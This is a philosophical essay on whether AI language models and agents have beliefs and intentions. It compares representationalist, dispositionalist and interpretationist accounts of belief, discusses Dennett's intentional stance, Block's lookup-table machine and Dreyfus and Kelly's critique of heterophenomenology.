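# Do AI systems have beliefs and intentions, or only dispositions that look like them?

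## What it means to say that something believes or intends

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be true. To intend something is to have committed oneself to doing it. People explain and predict one another's behavior in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, they might say that Maria went to the kitchen because she wanted white coffee, believed there was milk in the fridge and intended to get it. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology, and people now apply it to software too. Users say that a chatbot "thinks" they live in Paris, and programmers say that an agent "is trying" to make the tests pass.

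People who know the systems equally well disagree about whether such remarks are ever literally true. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to researchers' assumptions about meaning, representation and psychological attitudes, which often go unstated. These assumptions determine what researchers count as evidence. Someone who thinks of a belief as an inner record will want to look inside the machine, while someone who thinks of it as a pattern in conduct will want to watch what the machine does over a long period and in varied conditions.

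### Directedness, content and attitude

Maria's belief is about the milk and the fridge. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow that can aim its arrows at different targets. What a mental state is about need not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed, and Maria's belief is about milk in her fridge even if her flatmate finished it last night. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that nothing physical does.

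Intentionality is the property of being about something. Despite the similar names, intending is only one of the states that have it, along with hoping, fearing, remembering and believing. Intending has a special role in bringing about actions. So a researcher could show that a machine has states about the world without showing whether it intends anything.

The content of a state such as a belief or intention is how it represents the world as being, or what its owner is to bring about. A whole sentence often expresses this content. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" mean the same thing, and philosophers call their shared meaning a proposition. A propositional attitude is a stance someone takes towards a proposition, and people can take different attitudes towards the same one. Maria believes that there is milk in the fridge, her flatmate doubts it, and a guest hopes it is true. Most beliefs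 are as ordinary as Maria's, and people have few of them in mind at any moment. Maria still believes that there is milk in the fridge while she is asleep. Directedness does not obviously require a proposition, however. The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Sean Kelly argue that skilled coping, which is smooth, practised activity that needs no deliberation, engages with the world without any beliefs.

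Beliefs and desires also differ in what should change when they don't match the world. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, quote the standard illustration, Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper has made a mistake and should change the basket. If it doesn't match the detective's notes, the notes are wrong and the detective should correct them. Philosophers say that the two lists have opposite directions of fit. A belief is like the detective's record because it should match the world, while a desire or an intention is like the shopper's list because the world should be made to match it. Sobel and Copp think this contrast fails as a definition of belief and desire, but it is still a useful way to describe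 the difference. John Searle uses the term "conditions of satisfaction" for what must be the case for a belief to be true or an intention to be carried out. According to a 1984 review of his *Intentionality*, his theory is that the content of a state determines those conditions, while the kind of state determines the direction of fit.

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) begins by distinguishing intention for the future, intentional action, and the intention with which someone acts. Maria may intend to bake on Sunday, pour milk intentionally, and pour it with the intention of making coffee. Most philosophers of action now explain all three by a mental state of intending, because a person can intend to write a book review without having opened the book. Anscombe's followers reply that anyone who intends to do something has already begun doing it, even if there is little to see. On either view, intending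 to do something is more than wanting it most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports that Michael Bratman in particular emphasised commitment.

People also do some things intentionally without intending them. The encyclopedia's example, adapted from Anscombe, is a man who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he learns the water is poisoned. He poisons the household intentionally, though he neither wants nor intends the harm.

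### Three accounts of belief

What does it consist in, that Maria believes there is milk in the fridge?

Representationalists answer that she has a representation with that content stored in her mind, available when she needs it. When she wants white coffee, she retrieves it, works out what to do, and walks to the kitchen. When someone asks whether there is milk, she retrieves it again and says yes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), probably most philosophers of mind today accept most of this picture. They disagree about the format of the representations. Jerry Fodor thought they were sentences in an inner "language of thought", while others think they are more like maps. They agree that a representation must also play the role of a belief in inference and planning, since a daydream could equally well include a representation of milk in the fridge.

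For a representationalist, then, Maria's trips to the fridge are only evidence of her belief. The attribution is false if she has no representation with the right content, or if she has one that never enters into her reasoning. A single lapse, such as buying a second carton on the way home, is weak evidence against the belief, because the representationalist can say that she had it but failed to retrieve it. This view can lead to attributing contradictory beliefs, as Schwitzgebel (2022) points out in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*. Eric Mandelbaum, a leading representationalist, holds that a person who hears that dogs are made of paper believes it, even after rejecting it as absurd, because the representation has been stored and has begun to influence their thinking. On this view, the same person also believes that dogs are not made of paper, since both representations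 can be stored at once.

Schwitzgebel is a dispositionalist. A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain conditions; salt is disposed to dissolve in water even when it is dry. On his account, Maria believes there is milk in the fridge if she is disposed to go there when she wants some, to say yes when asked, to conclude that there is something to drink in the house, and to be surprised if she finds the shelf empty. These dispositions may or may not depend on a stored representation.

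For a dispositionalist, the evidence that Maria believes there is milk is the overall pattern of her conduct and reactions, and breaks in that pattern count against saying that she does. Suppose she sincerely says there is milk, but buys more every day and is never surprised to find the shelf empty. The dispositionalist will say that she only partly believes it. Schwitzgebel compares belief to a personality trait, which people can have to a degree. He describes how he once knew the surname of his college roommate's best friend, later could only pick it out from alternatives, and finally could not do even that. He finds no precise moment when he lost the belief. Since the evidence is how Maria acts and reacts, a brain scan that found no inner sentence about milk would not show that she lacks the belief.

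Interpretationists start from how someone else would make sense of Maria. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a being with a wholly unfamiliar language and has to work out both what its words mean and what it believes from its behaviour in its surroundings. A believer is a being that such an interpreter could come to understand. Daniel Dennett's version relies on prediction from the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For interpretationists, all publicly observable behaviour is evidence, and an attribution fails when a better interpretation does without it. Maria opens the fridge every morning, which suggests she believes there is milk in it, but if she takes out her insulin each time and drinks her coffee black, the best interpretation no longer needs that belief. Sometimes two incompatible interpretations work equally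 well. Davidson and Dennett both accept that there may then be no fact about which is right, whereas a representationalist would expect the answer to depend on what is inside Maria's head.

The encyclopedia's article on belief describes a case on which the accounts disagree. Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction, arrives by spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even without examining his internal structure. Dispositionalists and interpretationists accept that judgment. Representationalists must either withhold judgment until they know what is inside him or argue that nothing could behave like Rudolfo without inner representations.

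Those who think beliefs are stored representations argue that such representations explain how we think and act. Anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi, and Fodor thought the natural explanation was that thoughts have parts which can change places. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that a stored representation explains how a belief causes behaviour, whereas a list of dispositions only describes the behaviour. Schwitzgebel grants that something inside causes the behaviour, but denies that it must be an item with the same content as the belief, any more than an extravert must have a switch inside set to "E". He seems right about what defines belief, though believers may still turn out to have such items, as he also allows.

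### Behaviour, desire and feeling

An older form of dispositionalism tried to define each belief by the behaviour that goes with it. In 1957 Roderick Chisholm pressed the objection that how a person acts on a belief also depends on their other beliefs and desires. A person who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also think umbrellas keep rain off and would rather stay dry. Someone who has the same belief but enjoys getting wet leaves the umbrella at home.

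Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other. On his 1984 account, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true, along with everything else one believes. Suppose Maria walks to the fridge. Her walk fits a belief that there is milk in the fridge together with a desire for white coffee, but it also fits a belief that there is orange juice there together with a desire for juice. Because a single action is never enough to settle which pair she has, the claim that she believes there is milk has to rest on her dispositions as a whole, and on whether they are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to get what it desires.

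Stalnaker's definitions don't mention experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the term "narrow dispositionalism" for views like this, which count only dispositions to behave in certain ways and, in some versions, to move between mental states, as in drawing a conclusion. Wide dispositionalism also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as the feeling of surprise at the empty shelf. On a narrow view, even a simple program that learns by trial and error might have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals. On Schwitzgebel's wide view, a system with all the right behaviour and inferences but no experience would be at best a borderline case of a believer.

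One reason to widen the account is that some people never show what they believe. The encyclopedia's example is a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet about it. His silent disapproval seems to be part of what makes him count as believing this. But the conclusions he draws in private would serve as well, and they need not involve any special feeling. The example therefore supports counting something hidden, but it doesn't show that this has to be conscious experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say they know of no argument from Schwitzgebel that would favour his view over a narrow one that already counts inferences. Moore and Botterill (2023) argue in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that dispositionalism fails even with feelings and inferences added.

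### When "only dispositions" is an objection

On a narrow dispositionalist view, to believe something is just to have the right dispositions, so an AI system that had them would have the belief itself, not something that only looks like it. A philosopher who holds this view can still object that a system has too few of these dispositions, or that they do not form a coherent pattern. Schwitzgebel distinguishes intellectualists, for whom sincere assent is nearly enough for belief, from pragmatists like himself, who also require the person to live accordingly. He therefore distrusts questionnaires, which show what people say but may miss how they act. The same caution applies to a chatbot's answers about itself.

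The distinction between having beliefs and having only the dispositions matters to philosophers who think belief requires something more, though they disagree about what. Representationalists require an inner state with the right content. Ned Block described a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each remark in a gigantic database of all possible exchanges and printing the matching reply. On the representationalist view, this machine would have the verbal dispositions of a believer but no beliefs. Philosophers who tie belief to consciousness would deny that any system that feels nothing has beliefs, whatever its internal structure.

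Other philosophers hold that a belief must be subject to norms, standards by which a state can be right or wrong. Nishi Shah and David Velleman argue that to think of an attitude as a belief is to think of it as correct only if its content is true. If Maria believes there is milk left and there is none, she is mistaken. Salt that fails to dissolve has made no mistake, and a critic may say that a program that prints a falsehood has made none either, because it has failed only by its users' standards, which may not be its own. This requirement is compatible with most accounts of what a belief is, since it only adds a condition that any belief must meet. Inspecting a network may reveal the representations that representationalists require, but it would not by itself show that the network feels anything, or that an error in it counts as an error by any standard of its own.

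### Language models, chatbots and agents

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large arrangement of simple units in layers, with a number called a weight on each connection between them. It operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "The cat sat on the", the network converts each token into a list of numbers, revises the lists layer by layer using the other tokens as context, and then produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Engineers call the numbers computed during a run activations. These are temporary, while the weights stay the same from one run to the next. The weights come from training. In pretraining, developers run the network over a large body of text, often trillions of words, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to raise the probability of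 the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which can continue any text plausibly but is bad at following instructions.

Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Developers train it on examples of good replies, and then on ratings by people or other AI systems, to make helpful, honest and harmless answers more likely. Many of the most advanced models also learn at this stage to write out a "reasoning trace" before they answer. The persona, the character that a user meets in conversation, depends on this training and on the prompt. An agent is a language model inside a larger program that connects it to tools, such as a search engine or a company's files. The program feeds the results back to the model as text, so that the model can take many steps towards a goal. Often the program also keeps notes of what has happened and what to do next. In a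 simulated village from 2023 that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe, each agent had a file of observations in plain English, which the model used to plan the agent's day.

The fact that a language model predicts tokens does not show that it cannot do anything as sophisticated as reasoning. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. Post-training optimises for other things, and the objective that shaped a system is not a full description of what the system does. The mechanics do raise the question of what exactly would hold the beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that questions about representation primarily concern the language model, while questions about dispositions to act concern the chatbot built on it. Systems also differ in memory. If a user mentions the milk in the fridge to a chatbot that keeps no notes, the remark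 affects the chatbot's activations while it is in the text being processed, but the conversation does not change the weights. An agent that writes the remark to a file can use it the next day.

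## How the intentional stance turns behaviour into beliefs

Dennett attributes beliefs to a system in order to predict what it will do. The predictor does not have to know where in the system those beliefs might be, or whether they are in any one place. Dennett calls this method the intentional stance, and in *True Believers* (1981) he claims that any system whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in many cases is a believer in the fullest sense.

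### From a situation to a prediction

Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a system treats it as a rational agent. They work out which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will do what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do. Suppose Maria put a carton of milk in the fridge last night. She ought to believe that it is there, and she likes white coffee in the morning, so her flatmate predicts that she will go to the fridge when she gets up. He can do this without asking her or knowing anything about her brain.

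The rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. If a man watches someone load a gun and later claims he didn't know it was loaded, we don't believe him. The restriction to his interests excludes facts such as the number of spectacles and trousers in the room, which he could have counted but had no reason to. Dennett admits that the rule attributes somewhat too much, because people forget things, and that it misses false beliefs. A false belief needs a separate explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the next bar stool is right that he is in a bar, that there is a stool beside him and that he seems to see a snake.

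To attribute desires, the predictor starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds whatever the system believes will help it get them. Speech makes this harder because it lets people express very specific desires. A diner can ask for a two-egg mushroom omelette and white Burgundy, a desire nobody could attribute to a creature without language. Speech also forces people to state their desires more exactly than they held them, as in Dennett's joke about a waiter who asks a customer how many baked beans he wants. Dennett thinks the same pressure makes beliefs seem more precise than they are, and tempts people to suppose that beliefs are sentences stored in the head.

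The predictor also starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers her estimate when the system does worse. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explains why with the example of a mouse that sees a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Unless she assumes that the mouse will draw the obvious conclusion, she can't use its beliefs about the cat and the cheese to predict which way it will run. She also needs to know the mouse's desires to infer its beliefs from its behaviour, and vice versa. Dennett accepts this circularity. He thinks that an animal's needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the expectation that natural selection has designed it well give her enough to start from. With a machine, she has to rely on what its designers built it to do.

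### The chess computer and the thermostat

The intentional stance has two alternatives. From the physical stance, the predictor applies the laws of nature to what the system is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, she ignores the materials and assumes that the system will do what its design is for. Almost anyone can tell from the front of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, only the physical stance will help predict what it does. Borgo, Garbacz and Vermaas (2010) distinguish two versions of the design stance, one of which requires the predictor to take the intentional stance towards a designer.

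The opponent of a chess computer can take any of the three stances. She could in principle trace the electrical energy through the machine until it printed a move, but this would be hopelessly laborious. She could follow the program's instructions, but Dennett reported that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. Her best hope is to ask which move would be most rational, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the information the machine has about the board. In a typical position only about half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, so she can rule out most moves even when she can't settle on one. Her prediction will fail where the program has a weakness, just as a design-stance prediction fails when a part breaks.

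A thermostat can also be described in intentional terms, as believing the room is too cold, wanting it warmer and so turning on the boiler. Such descriptions are too easy to find. Dennett notes that even his lectern could be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He rejects this description because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put, so attributing beliefs and desires to it doesn't improve anyone's predictions. The thermostat's description is slightly more useful, since it may help someone who doesn't know how the device works. An engineer can do without it, though even the engineers needed the intentional stance for the chess computer.

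Dennett's account seems to make belief depend on how clever the observer is. Robert Nozick objected that Martians with superhuman physics could predict everything people do from the movements of particles, and so might see people the way people see thermostats. Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. Countless other movements, or another broker altogether, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't see this could predict the order exactly without understanding what had happened.

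*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a test that sharpens the contrast between the thermostat and the chess computer. An intentional explanation adds something when it brings together behaviours that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells, and these episodes may have nothing chemical in common that sets them apart from the rest of its behaviour. In a simple thermostat, one mechanism, such as a metal strip that bends as it cools, explains every closing of the switch. The chess computer passes the test much more easily. It may protect its queen by moving her, blocking an attack or capturing the attacker, and the electrical events in the three cases need have little in common except that they save the queen. This is a better reason for preferring the attribution of beliefs to the chess computer than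 the difficulty of predicting the machine in other ways, because it would still hold if an engineer found another way to predict it.

Richer connections to the world also make a belief more definite. With a different sensor and output, the thermostat's mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the device itself makes its states about heat. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer the cold from being in Winnipeg in December, and the job of buying the boiler's fuel. Each addition narrows the range of surroundings in which the device would still work, until in practice it could only be dealing with heat and with this room. Dennett sees no point in this progression at which real representation begins, and thinks people are just much further along it.

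By this measure the chess computer is not far ahead of the thermostat. Its inputs and outputs are moves, and it would do equally well at any other game with the same structure. In 1971 Dennett called its rationality "pinched and artificial", and wrote that the predictions would be the same whether one spoke of its beliefs or its "Intentional whatnots". His later claim that such systems really do believe things is much stronger, and it depends on what he takes a belief to be.

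### Beliefs as real patterns

A loaded van tips over if its centre of gravity moves too far to one side. This point is an abstraction that physicists define from the distribution of the van's weight, so nobody could find it by taking the van apart. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that beliefs are abstractions of this kind. He contrasts them with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. That point is as exact as any centre of gravity, but it is useless. Centres of gravity are worth taking seriously because they help people describe real forces, and beliefs because they help people describe a real pattern in what believers do.

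Dennett uses six pictures, each made of 900 black and white dots, to explain what makes a pattern real. The same program produced them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, and then adding random noise, more to some pictures than to others. Sending a picture exactly by listing its dots one by one takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, sending the rule with a list of exceptions takes fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. In the noisiest picture, there are so many exceptions that using the rule saves no bits.

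Dennett then applies the idea to John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it was, a cell with exactly three turns or stays on, and all others are off. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, although no individual cell moves. Mathematicians have shown that gliders and similar shapes could make up a general-purpose computer, and William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing version would need about 10<sup>13</sup> cells. Such a computer could play chess. An observer could predict its next move with certainty by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or she could spend a few minutes working out its best move and usually be right. Dennett thinks people are in much the same position when they predict one another. Anyone can predict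 that a man will duck when a brick flies at his head, but not by tracing the light from the brick through his nervous system.

Although Dennett sometimes calls beliefs "theorists' fictions", an interpreter doesn't simply invent them. She can choose whether to look for the pattern, but whether her predictions come true isn't up to her. Dennett also thinks that beliefs affect what happens. A restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a crowd more reliably in New York than in Tokyo, because more of the people who see it in New York come to believe that lunch is free. Changing the typeface would make far less difference.

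Fodor would say that the pattern in people's behaviour imperfectly reflects a more exact pattern in the brain, made of sentences in the language of thought. Dennett answers that many small processes can produce an orderly result when evolution or learning has tuned them, much as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. In 1981 Dennett expected some loose version of the language of thought to prove correct, because he could not see how else a brain of limited size could cope with so many situations. He denies only that success in attributing beliefs already proves it.

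The dot test needs an added condition: for beliefs to be real patterns, attributing them has to capture something that simpler descriptions of the same behaviour leave out. The behaviour of a lectern that never moves is easy to compress, but the short description doesn't have to mention beliefs. Dennett's treatment of the lectern relies on this condition, although his definition of a real pattern doesn't include it.

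### From reports to a catalogue of beliefs

Dennett treats what people say about their own experience in a similar way, using a method he calls heterophenomenology, the study of someone else's experience. In *Who's On First?*, Dennett (2003) starts from the sounds a subject makes with their mouth and any button presses to which the experimenter has given a meaning. The experimenter interprets these as reports, questions and corrections, and lists what the subject believes about their experience. In doing so, she assumes that the subject can communicate meaningfully, so the method could not show on its own that a chatbot means what it prints.

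A researcher cataloguing a subject's beliefs does not decide whether they are true. Dennett compares her to someone reading a novel, who works out what happens in the story without asking whether it really happened. Subjects have complete authority over how things seem to them, but none over what is going on inside them. He jokes that if someone burst into his laboratory shouting that the building was on fire, he would write down that the subject believed this and ask what it was like.

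In a 1971 experiment he describes, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of line drawings and had them press one button if both drawings showed the same object from different angles, and another if they showed different objects. Most said they did this by turning one figure in their mind's eye. Their response times rose linearly with the angle between the figures, and for practised subjects each additional 60 degrees added about a second. The catalogue for this experiment includes the subjects' belief that they rotated an image. It remained unclear whether anything in their heads worked like a rotating image, and Zenon Pylyshyn and others soon proposed different explanations of the timings.

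Sometimes the subject cannot settle the matter either. If experimenters flash a word on a screen and immediately cover it with a blank rectangle, people may sincerely deny having seen it. Yet when asked to complete "fri_", those shown "cold" tend to write "frigid" and those shown "scared" tend to write "fright". They may have been conscious of the word and immediately forgotten it, or they may never have been conscious of it. Dennett leaves both possibilities open until scientists have a theory, well supported by other cases, of what people can pick up only consciously.

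Joseph Levine objects that a theory of consciousness has to account for experiences themselves, as well as people's judgments about them. Dennett replies that if people have experiences they don't believe they have, these are as inaccessible to them as to the experimenter, and if they believe in experiences they don't have, the belief needs explaining. This seems right as advice about where to start collecting data. But it doesn't show that there is nothing more to experience than beliefs about it, and Dennett's own discussion of the flashed word allows that someone might have had a conscious experience that they sincerely deny. When a subject says that part of their experience is impossible to describe, Dennett adds that belief to the catalogue. Dreyfus and Kelly reject the assumption that beliefs can cover everything in this way, and Dennett has defended the method against them.

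### Restating the question for a robot

Dennett likes to ask what a disputed claim about the mind would mean to someone building a robot. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) asked this of the philosopher Ivan Fox, who had argued that people perceive the world through inner "surrogates" of objects rather than through representations. Dennett was then working with a team at MIT on Cog, a humanoid robot meant to learn by handling things, and he wanted to know what the team should build or avoid building if Fox was right. He wrote that the team would not care that Cog lacked "intrinsic intentionality" unless the lack would make it blunder about or fail to learn. If Cog could quickly find and remove a thorn, they would see little point in complaining that something was still missing.

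Dennett had already used an older robot, Shakey, in his book *Consciousness Explained* (1991). Engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey in the late 1960s. It moved on wheels, had a television camera, and pushed boxes and pyramids around in response to typed commands. To tell a box from a pyramid, its program found the boundaries between light and dark in the camera's image, reduced them to lines and classified the corners. Onlookers could watch the line drawings on a monitor, but Shakey worked the same way with the monitor off.

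Dennett imagines asking a more talkative version of the robot Shakey how it tells boxes from pyramids. It might answer that it looks for patterns in long strings of zeros and ones, that it draws lines around the edges in its mind's eye, or that some things just look boxy. The answer would depend on how much access the designers had given its speech program to the rest of the machine. If Shakey talked about drawing lines, the engineers could explain exactly which internal processes made the remark apt, even though there was no drawing inside it and nobody looking at one. People who say they rotate images in their minds may be right in the same loose way.

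Shakey makes it easier to see how a report can be informative without being literally true, because its engineers know both what it would report and what it does. But demanding a robot version of every dispute assumes that differences between minds must show up in what they can do. Someone who ties belief to consciousness would deny that Shakey experiences anything, however well it talks. Dennett concedes that some worthwhile questions about the mind may have no bearing on the robot Cog.

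### The machine with every answer stored

Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up replies in a gigantic table, to try to show that something could converse well without having any beliefs. Someone talking to the machine could predict its replies from the intentional stance as well as she could predict a person's, so by Dennett's definition it has beliefs. Block thinks the only intelligence on display is that of the programmers who wrote the replies.

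Dennett's *True Believers* contains the material for a reply, although he doesn't direct it at Block. Dennett argues that small increases in what a system can handle tend to multiply the internal complexity it needs. Suppose that at each turn a person might say any of only 1,000 things. After 30 turns there are 1,000<sup>30</sup>, or 10<sup>90</sup>, possible conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so nobody could build the table. Any real machine that conversed so well would have to produce its replies in some far more compact way, so its conversation would be good evidence of complex processing inside it.

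The reply succeeds for machines that anyone might actually meet, but it does not save the definition. Dennett claims that being predictable from the intentional stance is *all there is* to being a believer, and that should hold for imaginary machines too. He could add that the table has no senses, so its connection to the world, like the simple thermostat's, is too limited for its states to be about milk or fridges. But Block could give the machine a camera and extend the table to cover everything the camera might show.

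Dennett could also accept that the machine has beliefs. The pattern in its replies would be real, but it would exist because the programmers had thought about each conversation in advance, and their beliefs would explain the replies better than any that an observer attributed to the machine. To avoid calling the machine a believer, Dennett would have to require that a system produce its behaviour in the right sort of way. He does say that his criterion puts "a severe constraint on the internal constitution" of a believer, but this is a claim about what it takes in practice to behave so well. Block's example shows that the definition itself needs such a constraint.

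### When two interpretations fit

A different worry is that the intentional stance might allow several interpretations of the same behaviour, with no way to choose between them. Dennett responds with a comparison to codebreaking, borrowed from the computer scientist John McCarthy. A short coded message may have two unrelated solutions, but the longer the text, the less likely this becomes. People do and say so much that two radically different interpretations are very unlikely to fit them equally well. Dennett concluded in 1981 that the problem was practically negligible for human beings.

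Ten years later Dennett took a less extreme kind of disagreement more seriously. Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, and both predict her behaviour well, but their predictions sometimes differ. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown seems to have been right about her. But Jones always expected to be wrong sometimes, as Brown was when he predicted that she would order the steak and she chose the lobster. If each keeps being right in some of these disagreements, and neither can find anything in his failures that would help him improve, Dennett sees no deeper fact that makes one of them right about what Ella really believes.

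Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which are two ways of recording the same facts. Dennett thinks this understates the conflict, because rival interpretations can make different predictions, while switching temperature scales never changes whether we expect water to freeze. He also denies that every interpretation is acceptable. An interpreter might insist that Ella did not think the gun was loaded, because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. That story needs a second one to explain it, and the second needs a third. An interpretation that can be defended only by adding more stories like these is wrong.

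This answers the charge that interpretation is arbitrary, but Dennett is less convincing about why nothing else could decide between Brown and Jones. He grants that events in Ella's brain just before she fired would support Brown's account, and that earlier events might have done so too if anyone had looked closely enough. He replies that examining them means giving up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. That is true, but investigators can use more than one stance. If they found that a particular process regularly led to decisions like Ella's, and that it had been under way in her brain for a week, they would have good reason to prefer Brown's account of that week. Dennett's conclusion that there was no fact about what Ella had intended would be reasonable only if they found no such process.

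## The argument that skilled action involves no beliefs

Brown and Jones agree that beliefs lie behind Ella's actions, but disagree about which ones. Hubert Dreyfus thought that much of what people do involves no beliefs. A guest at a party backs away from someone who stands too close, steps over a bag on the floor and takes an offered hand, all without deciding to. Dreyfus called such smooth, practised activity skilled coping, and developed the idea from the work of Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. According to White, in *Hubert Dreyfus*, Dreyfus saw skilled coping as the central example of human intelligence and agency, and used it to argue against the traditional emphasis on intentions that people form by deliberating.

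Dreyfus and Kelly (2007), in *Heterophenomenology*, use this view to criticize Dennett's method of cataloguing people's beliefs from what they say. They argue that the method attributes beliefs to people who have none while they are absorbed in what they are doing. They also argue that it leaves out the demands people feel a situation makes on them, but the first objection does not depend on the second.

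### The runner and the streetcar

Edmund Husserl founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live through it. He hoped to describe everyday experience by reflecting on it, but came to see that reflecting on an experience changes it. He proposed that the phenomenologist split into two selves, one immersed in the world and the other observing without taking part. Dreyfus and Kelly compare this to dancing while watching where you put your feet, and say that hardly anyone has followed Husserl.

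Jean-Paul Sartre gave the example of running to catch a streetcar. While he runs, he is aware of the streetcar as something to be overtaken, but not of himself as someone running. The "I" appears only when he reflects on the chase. Sartre believed he could consult his memory of the chase without bringing in this "I" if he kept his attention on the streetcar rather than on his own state of mind. But he explained how only with the metaphor of a "conspiracy" with the earlier experience.

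Dennett's method seems to avoid the problem by giving the description to someone else. Dreyfus and Kelly imagine an experimenter who fits Sartre with a microphone and asks him to say what he is experiencing as he runs. At first he pants that he is straining every muscle to catch the thing. The experimenter tells him to be more careful and to report only what he finds in his experience before he reflects on it. In the end he just gasps "getting closer, getting closer", and the experimenter writes in her catalogue that the subject believes he is getting closer. Up to this last step, Dreyfus and Kelly think the method may well improve on Husserl's and Sartre's. Their objection to the last step can be set out as an argument:

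1. While he is absorbed in the chase, the runner says only "getting closer".
2. The experimenter writes that he believes he is getting closer, and means this as a description of his state of mind, not as shorthand for what he said.
3. Her note therefore adds two things that the runner did not mention: a self who is having the experience, and a belief which that self holds.
4. She may add them only if she has an independent reason to think they were implicit in the gasp.
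5. She has no such reason.
6. So she has attributed a belief without evidence.

Immanuel Kant claimed that a person must be able to attach "I think" to any of their representations. If he was right, a self was implicit in the gasp all along, which might seem to provide the reason that is missing according to the fifth premise. Dreyfus and Kelly answer that appealing to Kant here assumes the point in dispute, which is whether reflection adds something new to an experience.

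The second premise is more doubtful. Dreyfus and Kelly say the experimenter adds content to the runner's mind, which would be true if a belief were an item in the mind. But if a belief is a pattern in conduct, as Dennett holds, the experimenter adds nothing to the runner, just as an engineer adds no part to a van by working out its centre of gravity. Dreyfus and Kelly know Dennett holds this view and call it the second half of a sleight of hand. They say he first turns all experience into beliefs and then calls beliefs theorists' fictions, which leaves the mind empty. But they can't easily accuse him of both filling the runner's mind with beliefs and emptying it, because beliefs that are fictions of this kind add nothing to the mind.

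A contributor to *A Note on Heterophenomenology*, an online discussion of the method, defends Dennett by distinguishing a thin sense of "belief" from a thick one. Attributing a belief in the thick sense means making a claim about the representations in a person's brain, for example that they are sentences in a language of thought. The contributor says that Dennett uses only the thin sense, because nobody could discover the format of the brain's representations from what people say. This protects the experimenter's note but makes it harder to defend Dennett's claim that his method covers "all the ground" of human consciousness. If a thin belief is little more than what a person's words convey, a complete list of such beliefs could still leave out much of what the runner experienced.

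### Expressing a belief and reporting one

Dreyfus and Kelly also say that the experimenter treats the gasp as the result of reflection, as if the runner had said "I believe the streetcar is getting closer". Dennett can reply that expressing a belief differs from reporting one, a distinction he drew in response to criticism from another phenomenologist, Zahavi, in *Killing the straw man* (2007). Someone who looks out of the window and says "It's raining" expresses a belief but reports the weather. She would have to talk about herself to report the belief.

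The runner can likewise express a belief about the streetcar without thinking about himself or his beliefs. The experimenter adds the words "the subject believes" to record whose belief it is. A doctor can write that a baby has a fever without implying that the baby thinks of itself as feverish. So the third premise is wrong about the self, at least if it means that the experimenter credits the runner with thinking about himself.

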